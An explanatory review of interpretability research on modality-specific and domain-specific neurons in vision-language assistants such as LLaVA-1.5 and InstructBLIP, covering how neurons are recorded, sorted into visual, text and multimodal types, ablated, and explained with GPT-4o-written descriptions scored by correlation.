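# Modality-specific and domain-specific neurons in large vision-language assistants

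## How an image enters a language model, and what a neuron is there

Vision-language assistants take an image and text and answer in text. LLaVA, InstructBLIP and Qwen2-VL are openly available examples. Each has a vision encoder that turns pixels into vectors, a language model that produces the answer, and a small network, called the connector, that links the two. The language model contains several hundred thousand neurons, units that each output one number for every piece of input. Since 2023, researchers have looked for neurons that are tied to one kind of input. A modality-specific neuron responds strongly to image content or to text, but not to both. A domain-specific neuron fires much more often on one kind of image, such as medical scans or satellite pictures, than on others.

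Calling something a "medical neuron" suggests that the model uses it to process medical images. This is a stronger claim than saying that the neuron tends to be active when the model receives such an image. Whether the evidence supports the stronger claim depends on how these models work and what researchers measure when they record a neuron.

### From pixels to image tokens

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a vector for each, and works on the resulting sequence of vectors. These vectors don't have to come from words. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the paper that introduced LLaVA. They took the image features produced by the vision encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and multiplied them by a single matrix W. The result is H = W·Z, where Z holds the image features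 and H holds the image tokens, which are vectors that each stand for part of an image and have as many components as a word's vector.

Suppose LLaVA-1.5, released later the same year, is given a photograph of a cat in a tree and the question "What animal is this?" The encoder takes the image as a square of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide, which gives the 576 feature vectors reported in *Imp* (2024). Information passes between patches inside the encoder, so each output vector describes its patch in the context of the whole picture. The connector then converts each vector into an image token. In this version the connector is a two-layer network, because Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* that this worked better than the earlier single matrix. The 576 image tokens enter the language model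 along with the tokens of the question, and the model generates its answer one token at a time.

The image tokens keep the order of the patches, so a researcher can lay one neuron's 576 activations back out on the 24-by-24 grid and see where in the photograph the neuron fired.

InstructBLIP instead uses a connector called the Q-Former, which has a fixed set of learned vectors, the queries, that gather information from the encoder's output through attention. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023), in *InstructBLIP*, also feed the user's instruction into the Q-Former, so the features it extracts depend on the question. The Q-Former has 32 queries, as in *BLIP-2* (2023), and produces one image token for each. A query can draw on any part of the picture, so the 32 tokens do not form a grid. LLaVA was the only model for which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in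 Pre-Trained Transformer*, could draw heatmaps of where neurons fired.

Models also differ in which weights are trained on images. The original LLaVA was trained in two stages. The first used about 595,000 image-caption pairs and changed only the matrix W; the second used 158,000 examples of instructions with answers and also changed the language model's weights. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. In InstructBLIP the language model stayed frozen too, and instruction tuning changed only the Q-Former. So a neuron in InstructBLIP's language model that responds to pictures of churches has the same weights it had when the model handled only text. The connector must have learned to produce vectors that activate this existing neuron. In LLaVA the same observation is ambiguous, because the second stage may have changed what the neuron responds to.

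Newer assistants mostly keep the three-part layout. *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding redundant image tokens, describes a successor to InternVL2.5 that still has a vision encoder, followed by a small connector network and a language model. The number of image tokens now varies more. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, encodes several sub-images of one picture separately and joins their tokens into one sequence.

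### The feed-forward neuron

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The running total at one token position is called the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron as detecting a direction in the residual stream and adding a vector of its own to the stream.

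Most of the research on neurons in vision-language assistants concerns the feed-forward layers, which, as Pan and colleagues point out, hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters. In the simple form, the layer takes the current vector x and computes

act(x·W₁)·W₂

where act is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. One neuron corresponds to one column of W₁ and the matching row of W₂. The column supplies the input weights: the product of x with that column, passed through act, is the neuron's activation, a single number. The row supplies the output weights. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is its activation times its output row, and the layer's whole update is the sum of these products over all its neurons.

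LLaMA-type models use a more complicated version, and it has become the norm. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with this gated design, SwiGLU. Vicuna, the language model inside both LLaVA-1.5 and the InstructBLIP versions that neuron researchers usually study, has it as well, because its makers fine-tuned it from LLaMA. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, a gate vector g and a linear vector u, and its activation is

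Swish(g·x) × (u·x)

Swish resembles ReLU but is smooth and dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Gerstner and Schütze stress that a gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or negative activation, adding its output row in one context and subtracting it in another.

A neuron's activation is the product of Swish(g·x) and u·x, so the Swish output alone doesn't show what the neuron contributes. Suppose g·x is 2, which Swish turns into 1.76. If u·x is 3, the activation is about 5.3 and the neuron adds 5.3 times its output row. If u·x is −3, it subtracts the same amount, and if u·x is 0.1, it adds almost nothing. The Swish output is 1.76 in all three cases. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) describes recording this output to sort the neurons of LLaVA-1.5 into visual, text and multimodal ones. *MMNeuron* (Huo, Yan and colleagues,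 2024) writes the layer in its simple form and counts a neuron as active whenever the activation function's output exceeds zero. If g·x is −1 and u·x is −3, that output is −0.27, so the neuron counts as inactive, although it adds 0.8 times its output row. The recordings are still informative, because a neuron adds almost nothing when its gate is near zero, but they are closer to a record of when the gate opens than of how much the neuron contributes or in which direction.

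Xu and colleagues count 352,256 neurons in the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B, with 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. Counts that also include the vision encoder and the connector are higher. Huo and colleagues give 454,700 neurons for LLaVA-NeXT and 665,600 for InstructBLIP, both of which use a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as their language model. Each neuron has one activation per token, so the 576 image tokens of a single photograph in LLaVA-1.5 yield about 203 million activations (576 × 352,256). That is too many to inspect by hand, so each study needs a rule for what counts as firing, and the labels it gives neurons depend on that rule.

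### From the residual stream to a word

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final token position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

A toy model shows how one neuron can change the scores a model gives to words. Let the residual stream have two components and the vocabulary two words, "cat" with the column (2, 0) and "tree" with the column (0, 2). Suppose the residual stream is (1, 2) midway through the network. Multiplying it by the two columns gives "cat" a score of 2 and "tree" a score of 4. (Real models also normalise the vector before this multiplication, which the example omits.) A neuron with the output row (0.5, −0.25) then fires with an activation of 4. It adds (2, −1) to the stream, which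 becomes (3, 1), and the scores become 6 for "cat" and 2 for "tree". This raises the probability of "cat" from 12% to 98%. The neuron's direct contribution is 4 points for "cat" and −2 for "tree", which a researcher could calculate from its activation, its output row and the two columns without running the rest of the model.

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix early, to the stream as it stands after some middle layer. Huo and colleagues use it to follow image tokens through the language model. In their notation, this amounts to setting the updates of all later layers to zero, so the lens misses any changes those layers make. If a neuron in a later layer responds to the first component of the stream and adds (−2, 1), the stream returns to (1, 2) and the model answers "tree", even though the first neuron contributed directly to "cat".

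Something like this cancellation may be common. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models and found that neurons in the early and middle layers tend to add more of the direction they detect, while those in the later layers tend to remove it. They examined only weights, in models without vision, so their results do not show how often a particular image-driven contribution gets undone. Still, the results are enough reason not to treat a high score toward a word as an effect on the output.

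### The units in CLIP, and neurons with several meanings

The search for such neurons began in CLIP, a different kind of network. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that some units in CLIP respond to the same subject in different forms. The best-known unit, described in OpenAI's own account of the work, *multimodal neurons*, fires for photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character, and an image of the word "spider". The researchers compared these units to a cell that Quiroga and colleagues had found in a human brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name.

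"Multimodal" has a different meaning in the 2021 CLIP work than in later work on vision-language assistants. The CLIP neurons were in an image encoder, and the "text" that activated them was writing inside a picture. In a vision-language assistant, a multimodal neuron is a neuron in the language model that fires on both image tokens and ordinary text tokens. The 2021 result made it plausible that such neurons exist, but could not show that they do.

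Two of the CLIP findings anticipate later difficulties. One unit responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers could make CLIP classify a picture of a dog as a piggy bank by putting dollar signs on it. CLIP could also often recognise a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit, which suggests that a model can hold information without having a neuron for it. They guessed that the network held this information as a direction across many units, or in some more complicated shape.

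A neuron can also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Piggy banks and dollar signs share a theme, so the finance unit is perhaps better described as responding to one concept with many appearances, though where to draw that line is partly a matter of judgement. A common explanation for the clearly unrelated cases is superposition, which Gerstner and Schütze trace to Elhage and colleagues. On this account, the network represents concepts as overlapping directions, each spread over several neurons. In a layer with two neurons, for example, cats might activate the first, trees the second, and X-rays both at half strength. Later layers can tell the three apart by combining both activations. Someone who looks only at the first neuron's strongest responses will call it a cat neuron, and won't expect that switching it off makes an X-ray resemble a faint tree. Researchers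 disagree about how common superposition is. According to the same overview, Gurnee and colleagues take a middle position, in which interpretable features correspond to small combinations of neurons, and sometimes to just one.

### What an intervention has to show

Neither a neuron's firing nor its direct contribution establishes its function, so interfering with the neuron is a stronger test. Researchers usually deactivate it by setting its output to zero or another fixed value while the model runs, then observe what changes. Others add noise to the neuron's weights or rewrite them. A change in the model's output proves little by itself, because a large enough disturbance almost anywhere in a network will damage it.

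The usual control is to apply the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Pan and colleagues did this with LLaVA, which had described a picture as a tree with many branches and leaves against a blue sky. For each noun, they took the five neurons that contributed most to it and added random noise to those neurons' output rows. Doing this for "branches" turned the caption into gibberish, while doing the same to five random neurons left the caption unchanged.

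The mechanics of the neuron explain a good part of this result. A neuron's activation multiplies any noise in its output row before the noise reaches the residual stream. With noise of typical size 0.5, a neuron with an activation of 6 adds disturbances of about 3 to every component, while one with an activation of 0.01 adds about 0.005. The neurons that Pan and colleagues picked were bound to be fairly active, because their selection score grows with the activation. Random neurons may well have been nearly inactive. Deactivating such neurons also changes little, because their activations are already near zero. A random control therefore rules out that changing any five neurons would have the same effect, but changing any five active ones still might.

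Showing that an effect is specific to the chosen neurons requires an activation-matched control, which applies the same intervention to other neurons that are equally active on the same input. In gated models, the neurons should be matched on full activation, because two neurons with equally open gates can contribute very different amounts. If disturbing five other equally active neurons also destroys the caption, the test gives no reason to link the chosen five to the word in particular. Pan and colleagues did not run this control in their noise test.

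A neuron that passes may still be important to everything the model does. The gibberish caption no longer mentions branches or anything else, so it shows a loss of grammar rather than the loss of a particular concept. Researchers therefore also need to check that other abilities survive. Deactivating a "visual" neuron should hurt answers about images and leave answers to text-only questions mostly intact. Deactivating a medical neuron should hurt answers about scans but not answers about street scenes. The same check applies when the intervention is supposed to help, for example by reducing object hallucination, in which the model names objects that are not in the image. A model can avoid inventing objects by describing less, so researchers have to test whether it still names the ones that are there.

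## Sorting neurons by whether they fire on image tokens, text tokens or both

The most direct way to look for modality-specific neurons is to record every neuron while the model processes an image and a text, then check which tokens each neuron fires on. Xu and colleagues did this for every feed-forward neuron in the language model of LLaVA-1.5 7B. They report that some neurons are responsible for visual information only, some for text only and some for both, although they sorted the neurons only by which tokens they fired on.

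### From activations to a label

Xu and colleagues took about 23,000 pairs of an image and a detailed description from LLaVA-1.5's training data. The images are everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. They ran the model on each pair and recorded the output of every neuron's activation function at every image and text token. For each neuron, they kept only the 50 pairs (about 0.2%) in which it reached its highest activations.

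They convert each neuron's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where negative values become 0 and the neuron's own maximum becomes 10. A 10 therefore means that the neuron is firing as strongly as it ever does, though its raw activation may be smaller than another neuron's 3. The paper gives this scale when describing how GPT-4o wrote explanations of the neurons, and the sorting thresholds appear to use the same one.

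A sample counts as visual-activated if more than four image tokens have an activation above 2, and as text-activated if more than two text tokens have an activation above 3. A sample that meets only the image condition is visual, one that meets only the text condition is text, one that meets both is multimodal, and one that meets neither is unknown. The paper treats the proportions of these four kinds among the neuron's 50 samples, (p_v, p_t, p_m, p_u), as the probabilities that the neuron itself is visual, text, multimodal or unknown.

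Suppose a neuron has 20 visual samples, 5 text samples, 15 multimodal samples and 10 unknown ones. Dividing each count by 50 gives (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2). If every neuron must go into one class, this one is "visual-prone" because its visual share is the largest. (Xu and colleagues give an example with the same four numbers but call the neuron "text-prone", apparently by mistake.) "Visual-prone" fits poorly, because the neuron met the image condition in 35 of its 50 samples but also met the text condition in 20.

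The label also depends on thresholds that Xu and colleagues set by hand. Suppose exactly three text tokens were above 3 in ten of the 15 multimodal samples. If the rule required four text tokens instead of three, those ten samples would count as visual. Assuming its five text samples still passed, the neuron would then have (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and look much more like a visual neuron, even though its behaviour had not changed.

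### Shares and layers

Some neurons have a clear type. Xu and colleagues show one whose activation reaches 8 on image tokens and 0 on text tokens in the same sample, and another that reaches 7 on text tokens and 1 on image tokens. Their multimodal examples include a neuron that fires on the word for doughnuts and on image patches that show them. Another fires on words such as "walking", "running" and "standing", and on patches that show zebras doing these things.

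Only about 30.8% of neurons have a probability above 80% of belonging to one type. For a visual neuron, this means that at least 41 of its 50 samples are visual. Visual neurons above this threshold make up about 5.4% of all neurons, text neurons 14.2%, multimodal neurons 5.5% and unknown ones 5.7%. The remaining 69% or so, some 244,000 neurons, have no confident type. When Xu and colleagues assign every neuron to its most probable class, text-prone neurons are the largest group and the other three groups are similar in size.

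A neuron in the unclear 69% may respond to one concept in both modalities but often miss the text condition by a token, or it may be polysemantic. For example, a neuron that fires on snow in 25 photographs and on the word "several" in 25 other descriptions would get (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its multimodal probability is zero because it never fires on both modalities within one sample. A neuron that fires on patches of sky and on commas in the same samples would count as multimodal, since the rule doesn't require the image and text tokens to share a meaning. Xu and colleagues say that the meanings usually match, but they base this on looking at examples.

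Four separate classes may be the wrong format, because so many neurons fall between them. Wang (2025), in *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, uses fuzzy sets, in which a neuron can belong to a concept to some degree. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) does not sort individual neurons into types. It separates activity at image tokens from activity at text tokens within one run of the model, as Xu and colleagues do, and then maps which units rise and fall together in each.

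Xu and colleagues took the 3% of neurons with the highest probability for each type, about 10,000 per type, and counted them by layer. Visual and text neurons are common in the early and middle layers and rare in the late ones. Multimodal neurons are more common in the late layers. The trends are similar in InternVL 2.5 8B, an assistant from a different developer, so the pattern is not limited to LLaVA.

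The early and middle layers may process each modality separately, and the late layers may process them jointly. This is a plausible interpretation of the neuron counts, but the same pattern across layers could arise without joint processing. A feed-forward neuron processes one token at a time, so it cannot itself compare an image token with a text token. If the vectors at image tokens come to resemble word vectors as they pass through the network, a late neuron tied to the word "zebra" could fire on both kinds of token.

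One visual neuron in the language model's first layer fires on image patches that show trains. Only one round of attention has taken place in the language model by then, so most of the recognition must have happened in the vision encoder and the connector, and the neuron picks up a train signal that the image token already carried.

### Removing the unknown neurons

Xu and colleagues describe unknown neurons as responding weakly to both image and text tokens, and suggest that they may be redundant. To test this, they asked the model 1,000 visual questions about COCO images, first with all its neurons and then with more and more of the unknown neurons removed, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. For comparison, they also removed the same number of neurons at random.

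| Minimum probability of being unknown | Neurons removed | Accuracy without these neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (full model) | 0% | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 0.8 | 6.4% | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 0.7 | 10.2% | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 0.6 | 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

The paper emphasises that removing the unknown neurons does less damage than removing random ones. But the damage is still large, and it would be close to zero if the unknown neurons were idle. Removing 14.6% of the neurons, about 51,000, lowered the score by 6.7 points, compared with 11.3 for random removal. At every step, the loss is between 54% and 59% of the loss from removing random neurons.

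The comparison is a little less firm than the table suggests. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.2-point gap at the first step could be due to chance. The later gaps, of 3.6 to 4.6 points, are less likely to be. Xu and colleagues also report a single figure for each random removal, without the spread over repeated draws, and the damage can depend heavily on which neurons are drawn. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* reports that removing as few as four neurons can make LLaVA-1.5 7B collapse completely, while InstructBLIP collapses after a few thousand are removed. A better baseline would average over several draws, as *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) does with ten in its study of neurons tied to particular tasks.

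The random control is also not matched for activity, and unknown neurons by definition fire weakly or on few tokens. The difference from random removal is therefore less informative than the size of the remaining loss.

The sorting rule is a likely explanation, because a neuron can fire at full strength on one or two tokens in every sample and still count as unknown. Xu and colleagues show a text neuron that fires on the first word of each sentence. In a two-sentence description, it would fire on only two text tokens, one short of the minimum, so the sample would count as unknown. Neurons with such a narrow, regular function could easily matter to the model's answers.

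The data may also contribute, because Xu and colleagues sorted the neurons on detailed descriptions but tested the removal on questions. A neuron that helps to interpret a question or give a short answer may have rarely fired while the model processed descriptions. "Unknown" then means only that the neuron did not meet the conditions on detailed descriptions.

### What a neuron responds to at a token

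The labels record where a neuron fires, which is an imperfect guide to what it responds to. This matters most for the text neurons. In LLaVA's language model, each token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. Because the image comes before its description, the description cannot affect activations at image tokens, but every token of the description can carry information from the image.

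Suppose the description begins "The cat is sitting in a", and the next word should be "tree". The model chooses that word at the position of "a", so information about the tree has to get there from the image tokens. A neuron that responds to this information there fires on a text token. If it doesn't fire on the image tokens, the rule classifies it as a text neuron, even though it handles visual information and could be essential for describing pictures.

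Running the same descriptions without the images would separate the two cases. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, made a similar comparison but defined the neuron types differently. They asked models for facts about people and things in three ways: with text alone, with an image and a phrase such as "the person in the image", and with an image and the name. For each, they ranked neurons by contribution score (a neuron's direct contribution to the answer word), computed at the last input token, and took the highest. Their "visual" neurons are therefore those that help with the answer when the subject appears only in the picture, regardless of where else they fire.

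In InstructBLIP the text set and the visual set hardly overlapped, with an overlap of 0.018 for the top 50 neurons and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The set for image plus name was almost the same as the visual set, with an overlap of about 0.93, and shared almost no neurons with the text set. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the same fact through different pathways depending on whether there is an image. Behaviour gives this some support, because existing methods for editing a fact often changed the answer to queries with an image but not to text-only queries.

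However, the high overlap may largely reflect the presence of an image, regardless of what it shows, since giving the name as well as the picture made almost no difference to which neurons scored highest. Repeating the text-only questions with an irrelevant picture attached would test this. Fu and colleagues also found that the high-scoring neurons in LLaVA and Qwen-VL lie mostly in deep layers under all three conditions, whereas the four-way sorting by Xu and colleagues placed LLaVA's visual and text neurons mainly in the early and middle layers. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues measured firing, while Fu and colleagues measured a neuron's direct push toward a word.

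Visual neurons have a similar problem, because a neuron can fire on an image token without responding to the image's content. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) divides image tokens into "sink", "dead" and "alive" ones, and finds that only the alive tokens carry meaningful information about the picture. Removing some alive tokens lowered performance noticeably more than removing the same number of dead ones. The sorting rule treats all image tokens alike, so five sink or dead tokens above the threshold are enough to make a sample visual-activated, even if the neuron would fire on such tokens in any photograph. Plotting the activations over the image can expose these cases, but roughly 19,000 neurons are above the 80% mark, which is too many to check by eye.

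Writing in images, such as street signs and labels, also enters the model as image tokens, so a neuron that responds to it would count as visual. *From Heads to Neurons* suggests that this writing affects which neurons matter for captioning. It sorted neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL by the tasks they matter for, then compared the groups that captioning shares with other tasks. With ordinary images, the group most important for captioning was the one shared with both question answering and reading text. After the researchers masked the writing in the images, it was the group shared with question answering alone.

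Finally, the scale may favour text. *MoDES* (2025), a paper on making assistants run faster, found that feed-forward layers change text tokens much more than image tokens. It studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of each feed-forward layer, so the result may not carry over to LLaVA. If it does, many neurons reach their maximum on text. That maximum sets the top of the 0–10 scale and also determines which 50 samples count. A neuron that reaches 10 on a word in 60 descriptions, and 6 on image tokens in 5,000 other samples, could be classified as a pure text neuron. The lower threshold for image tokens (2 instead of 3) corrects at most part of this, because it doesn't change which samples are chosen. The method could therefore explain some of the surplus of text neurons (14.2%) over visual ones (5.4%).

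### Switching off the other types

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues removed only the unknown neurons, so they did not directly test the visual, text and multimodal neurons that their main claim is about. Other projects, including MINER and NeuPAT, have intervened on modality-specific neurons but chose them by other rules.

Besides comparing the damage on questions with and without images, researchers could test neurons directly by intervening only on image tokens or only on text tokens. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) does this for whole layers, replacing a layer's output with its average over many examples, separately for image tokens and text tokens. The same method could show whether a single visual neuron matters because of what it does at image tokens. Using the average also disturbs the model less than setting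 the output to zero, because the neuron keeps its typical output and loses only the variation between inputs.

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether switching off neurons tied to one culture, rather than one modality, does specific damage in newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL 7B. They picked the neurons using half of a set of about 10,000 questions on 25 cultural groups and measured the damage on the other half. Each time they switched off 1% of the feed-forward neurons, with a random set of the same size as a control. Switching off the neurons chosen for one culture disproportionately hurt performance on questions about that culture and had limited effects on the others. However, they counted firing over image and text tokens together, so their neurons have no modality label.

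The four-way sorting also leaves open how a neuron behaved before the model was trained on images. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) addresses this question by matching neurons one to one between a text-only model and a vision-language model with the same language backbone, and looking for those that are consistently active on reasoning tasks in both. The same matching could show whether LLaVA's multimodal neurons were already associated with the corresponding words in Vicuna or acquired their text response during training on images. None of these studies repeats the four-way sorting on a newer model, so the evidence for each category's share of neurons and its distribution across layers still comes from LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5.

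## Testing written explanations of neurons against their recorded activity

A person can guess what a visual neuron responds to by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but nobody can do this for every neuron in a model. Researchers therefore have a language model write a sentence explaining what each neuron responds to, and they need a way to check that explanation.

The usual check began with text-only models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a correct explanation of a neuron should be enough for a reader to predict where it fires in a new text. GPT-4, as the explainer, read excerpts on which a neuron of GPT-2 XL fired strongly, with the activation given for each token, and wrote a short explanation. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation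 at each token of test excerpts. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In its announcement under the same title, OpenAI described the vast majority of the explanations as poor. It reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, well under 1%.

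A high correlation also doesn't show that the neuron matters to the model's output. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a stricter version from the same project, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the model runs, and measures how much the model's output changes. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, and Xu and colleagues did the same when they extended the test to LLaVA-1.5.

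### Showing the explainer only the active patches

Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the explanations. It accepts images but doesn't divide them into the same patches as LLaVA, so a list of patch activations would be of little use. They instead covered each image with a mask that is more transparent where the neuron fires more strongly, leaving mainly the active patches visible. They gave GPT-4o eight worked examples and five masked images and asked it to summarise in one sentence what the neuron responds to.

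One visual neuron shows why the mask helps. Its five images all show indoor scenes with lamps. GPT-4o described the neuron as responding to "things related to indoor settings or rooms" when given the whole images, but to "things related to lamps" when given the masked ones. Both explanations fit the whole images, and the lamp explanation also fits the patches where the neuron fired.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this benefit with two neurons and give no average scores for unmasked images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar comparison in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*. They studied units of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to re-describe the activations of the vision encoders in Gemma 3 and InternVL3. They either hid the inactive patches or laid a heatmap over the picture, which leaves the surroundings visible. They examined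 the 300 units on which explanations from top images differed most in score from those of another method. For Gemma 3, the explainer named an animal instead of the background in 125 cases with heatmaps and 23 with masks. In one such error, it described a unit for dense branches as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms".

However, hiding the context can make explanations worse, because a few isolated patches can be hard to recognise without their surroundings. Ferrando and colleagues also generated new images from each explanation and checked whether the unit responded to them more than to random photographs. For Gemma 3, explanations written from masked images scored 0.72 on this test, compared with 0.79 for those written from heatmaps (0.5 is chance).

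### From a sentence to a score

GPT-4o also could not locate objects accurately enough to predict activations patch by patch, so Xu and colleagues used Grounded SAM 2, which outlines whatever a text prompt names. They gave it the explanation and a test image, then set the predicted activation to 1 for patches inside the outline and 0 for all others.

Suppose an image has only six patches, and a neuron's real activations are 8, 6, 1, 0, 3 and 0. The explanation is "lamps", and the outline covers the first two patches, so the predictions are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. The Pearson correlation is

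r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x stands for the real activations, y for the predicted ones, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. The real activations average 3, so they deviate from their average by 5, 3, −2, −3, 0 and −3. The predictions average 1/3 and deviate by 2/3 on the first two patches and by −1/3 on the rest. Multiplying the deviations patch by patch and adding up gives 8. The squared deviations add up to 56 and 4/3, so r = 8/√(56 × 4/3) ≈ 0.93.

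If the explanation were "indoor settings" and the outline covered the first five patches, the correlation would fall to 0.44. If the outline covered all six, the predictions would not vary, so the formula would divide by zero and the scorer would have to set a value by convention. Even the correct outline has a correlation below 1, because a prediction of "in" or "out" cannot reproduce the difference between activations of 8 and 6.

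For text tokens, GPT-4o simulates the neuron's activation by predicting a whole number from 0 to 10. A visual neuron's score is the correlation over image tokens only, a text neuron's is the correlation over text tokens only, and a multimodal neuron's is the average of the two.

### How little the visual explanations predict

Xu and colleagues drew 800 neurons at random from the confidently sorted neurons of each type. They wrote each explanation from the samples ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 among those that activated the neuron most, and tested it on the samples ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19. For comparison, they also wrote explanations from five samples drawn at random from all 23,000 and tested these on the same top-ranked samples. They repeated the procedure with InternVL 2.5.

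| Model and neuron type | Explained from top samples | Explained from random samples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| LLaVA-1.5, text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
| LLaVA-1.5, multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| InternVL 2.5, visual | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.016 |
| InternVL 2.5, text | 0.194 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| InternVL 2.5, multimodal | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.031 |

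All of these scores are low. A correlation of 0.16 means the outline accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a neuron's activation across patches. The visual neurons that the paper illustrates score much higher than average. An early-layer neuron with the explanation "scenes depicting groups of people gathered together" scores 0.66 and 0.62 on its two test images, and the weakest of the six visual examples scores 0.31.

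Choosing the strongest images instead of random ones adds only 0.020 to the visual score. The gain is about as small in InternVL 2.5, so it is unlikely to be specific to one model. It is harder to interpret because random samples are also informative. They still show GPT-4o where the neuron fires, and it may produce a correct explanation from weak activity. Much of the 0.140 score may also have nothing to do with the individual neuron. If many visual neurons fire on prominent foreground objects, outlining any prominent object will give a positive correlation. Scoring each neuron with an explanation written for a different neuron would show how much of the score does not depend on matching the explanation to the neuron.

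GPT-4o can predict a 3 for one word and a 9 for another, but Grounded SAM 2 can only include a patch or leave it out, so the scores don't show that visual neurons are harder to explain than text neurons.

### Bad explanations or neurons with several meanings

A low score could mean that GPT-4o described the neuron badly, or that no single description fits it. The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper gives examples of polysemantic neurons, which have several meanings. One visual neuron responds to people in some images and to a bracket in others. A text neuron fires on "There are" and "The table" in some descriptions and on "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in another. A multimodal neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots. The lamp neuron responds mainly to lamps throughout its 50 strongest samples. Xu and colleagues note that it is sometimes unclear whether a neuron has one meaning or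 several, since "airplane" and "airport" could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. They don't estimate how many neurons are polysemantic, so it is unclear how much these neurons contribute to the low average.

Evidence from GPT-2 XL suggests that explanation scores depend heavily on the choice of unit. Atkinson and Feucht report that neurons in layer 10 had an average score of 0.147. Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718. The explainer and simulator can therefore reach high scores when a unit has a describable meaning, although the comparison is biased toward the directions because the search optimized them for this score. However, OpenAI also found that scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations using counterexamples, and that humans wrote better explanations than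 GPT-4 did, so some of the low scores must be due to poor explanations.

With images, the outline is another likely cause of low correlations. Suppose a lamp covers 100 of the 576 patches, and a neuron fires equally strongly on only five of the lamp's patches (the minimum under the sorting rule), perhaps along the rim of the shade. "Lamps" is a reasonable explanation and the outline is perfect, but the correlation is only 0.20.

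*Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) supports this suspicion for sparse autoencoder units. The researchers used a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA model to explain units trained on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter one, also from masked images. They scored each explanation by the overlap between the outline and the active patches, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The average was only 0.20, yet human experts who checked 60 explanations agreed with 75% of them. Overlap isn't interchangeable with correlation: in the six-patch example, counting every patch above zero as active gives an overlap of 0.5, while the correlation is 0.93. Zhang and colleagues compare their 0.20 with 0.005 for random images, but a sparse unit is inactive in most images, so the overlap there would be near zero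 whatever the explanation.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with few new tools. An easy first step is to check how much a neuron's scores vary across its five test samples. If the explanation "people" predicts activity well in three images and not at all in two that show brackets, the neuron probably has two meanings. If all five scores are equally poor, the explanation or the outline is the more likely cause. Researchers could then have a person write the explanation to test the explainer, or draw the outline to test the simulator.

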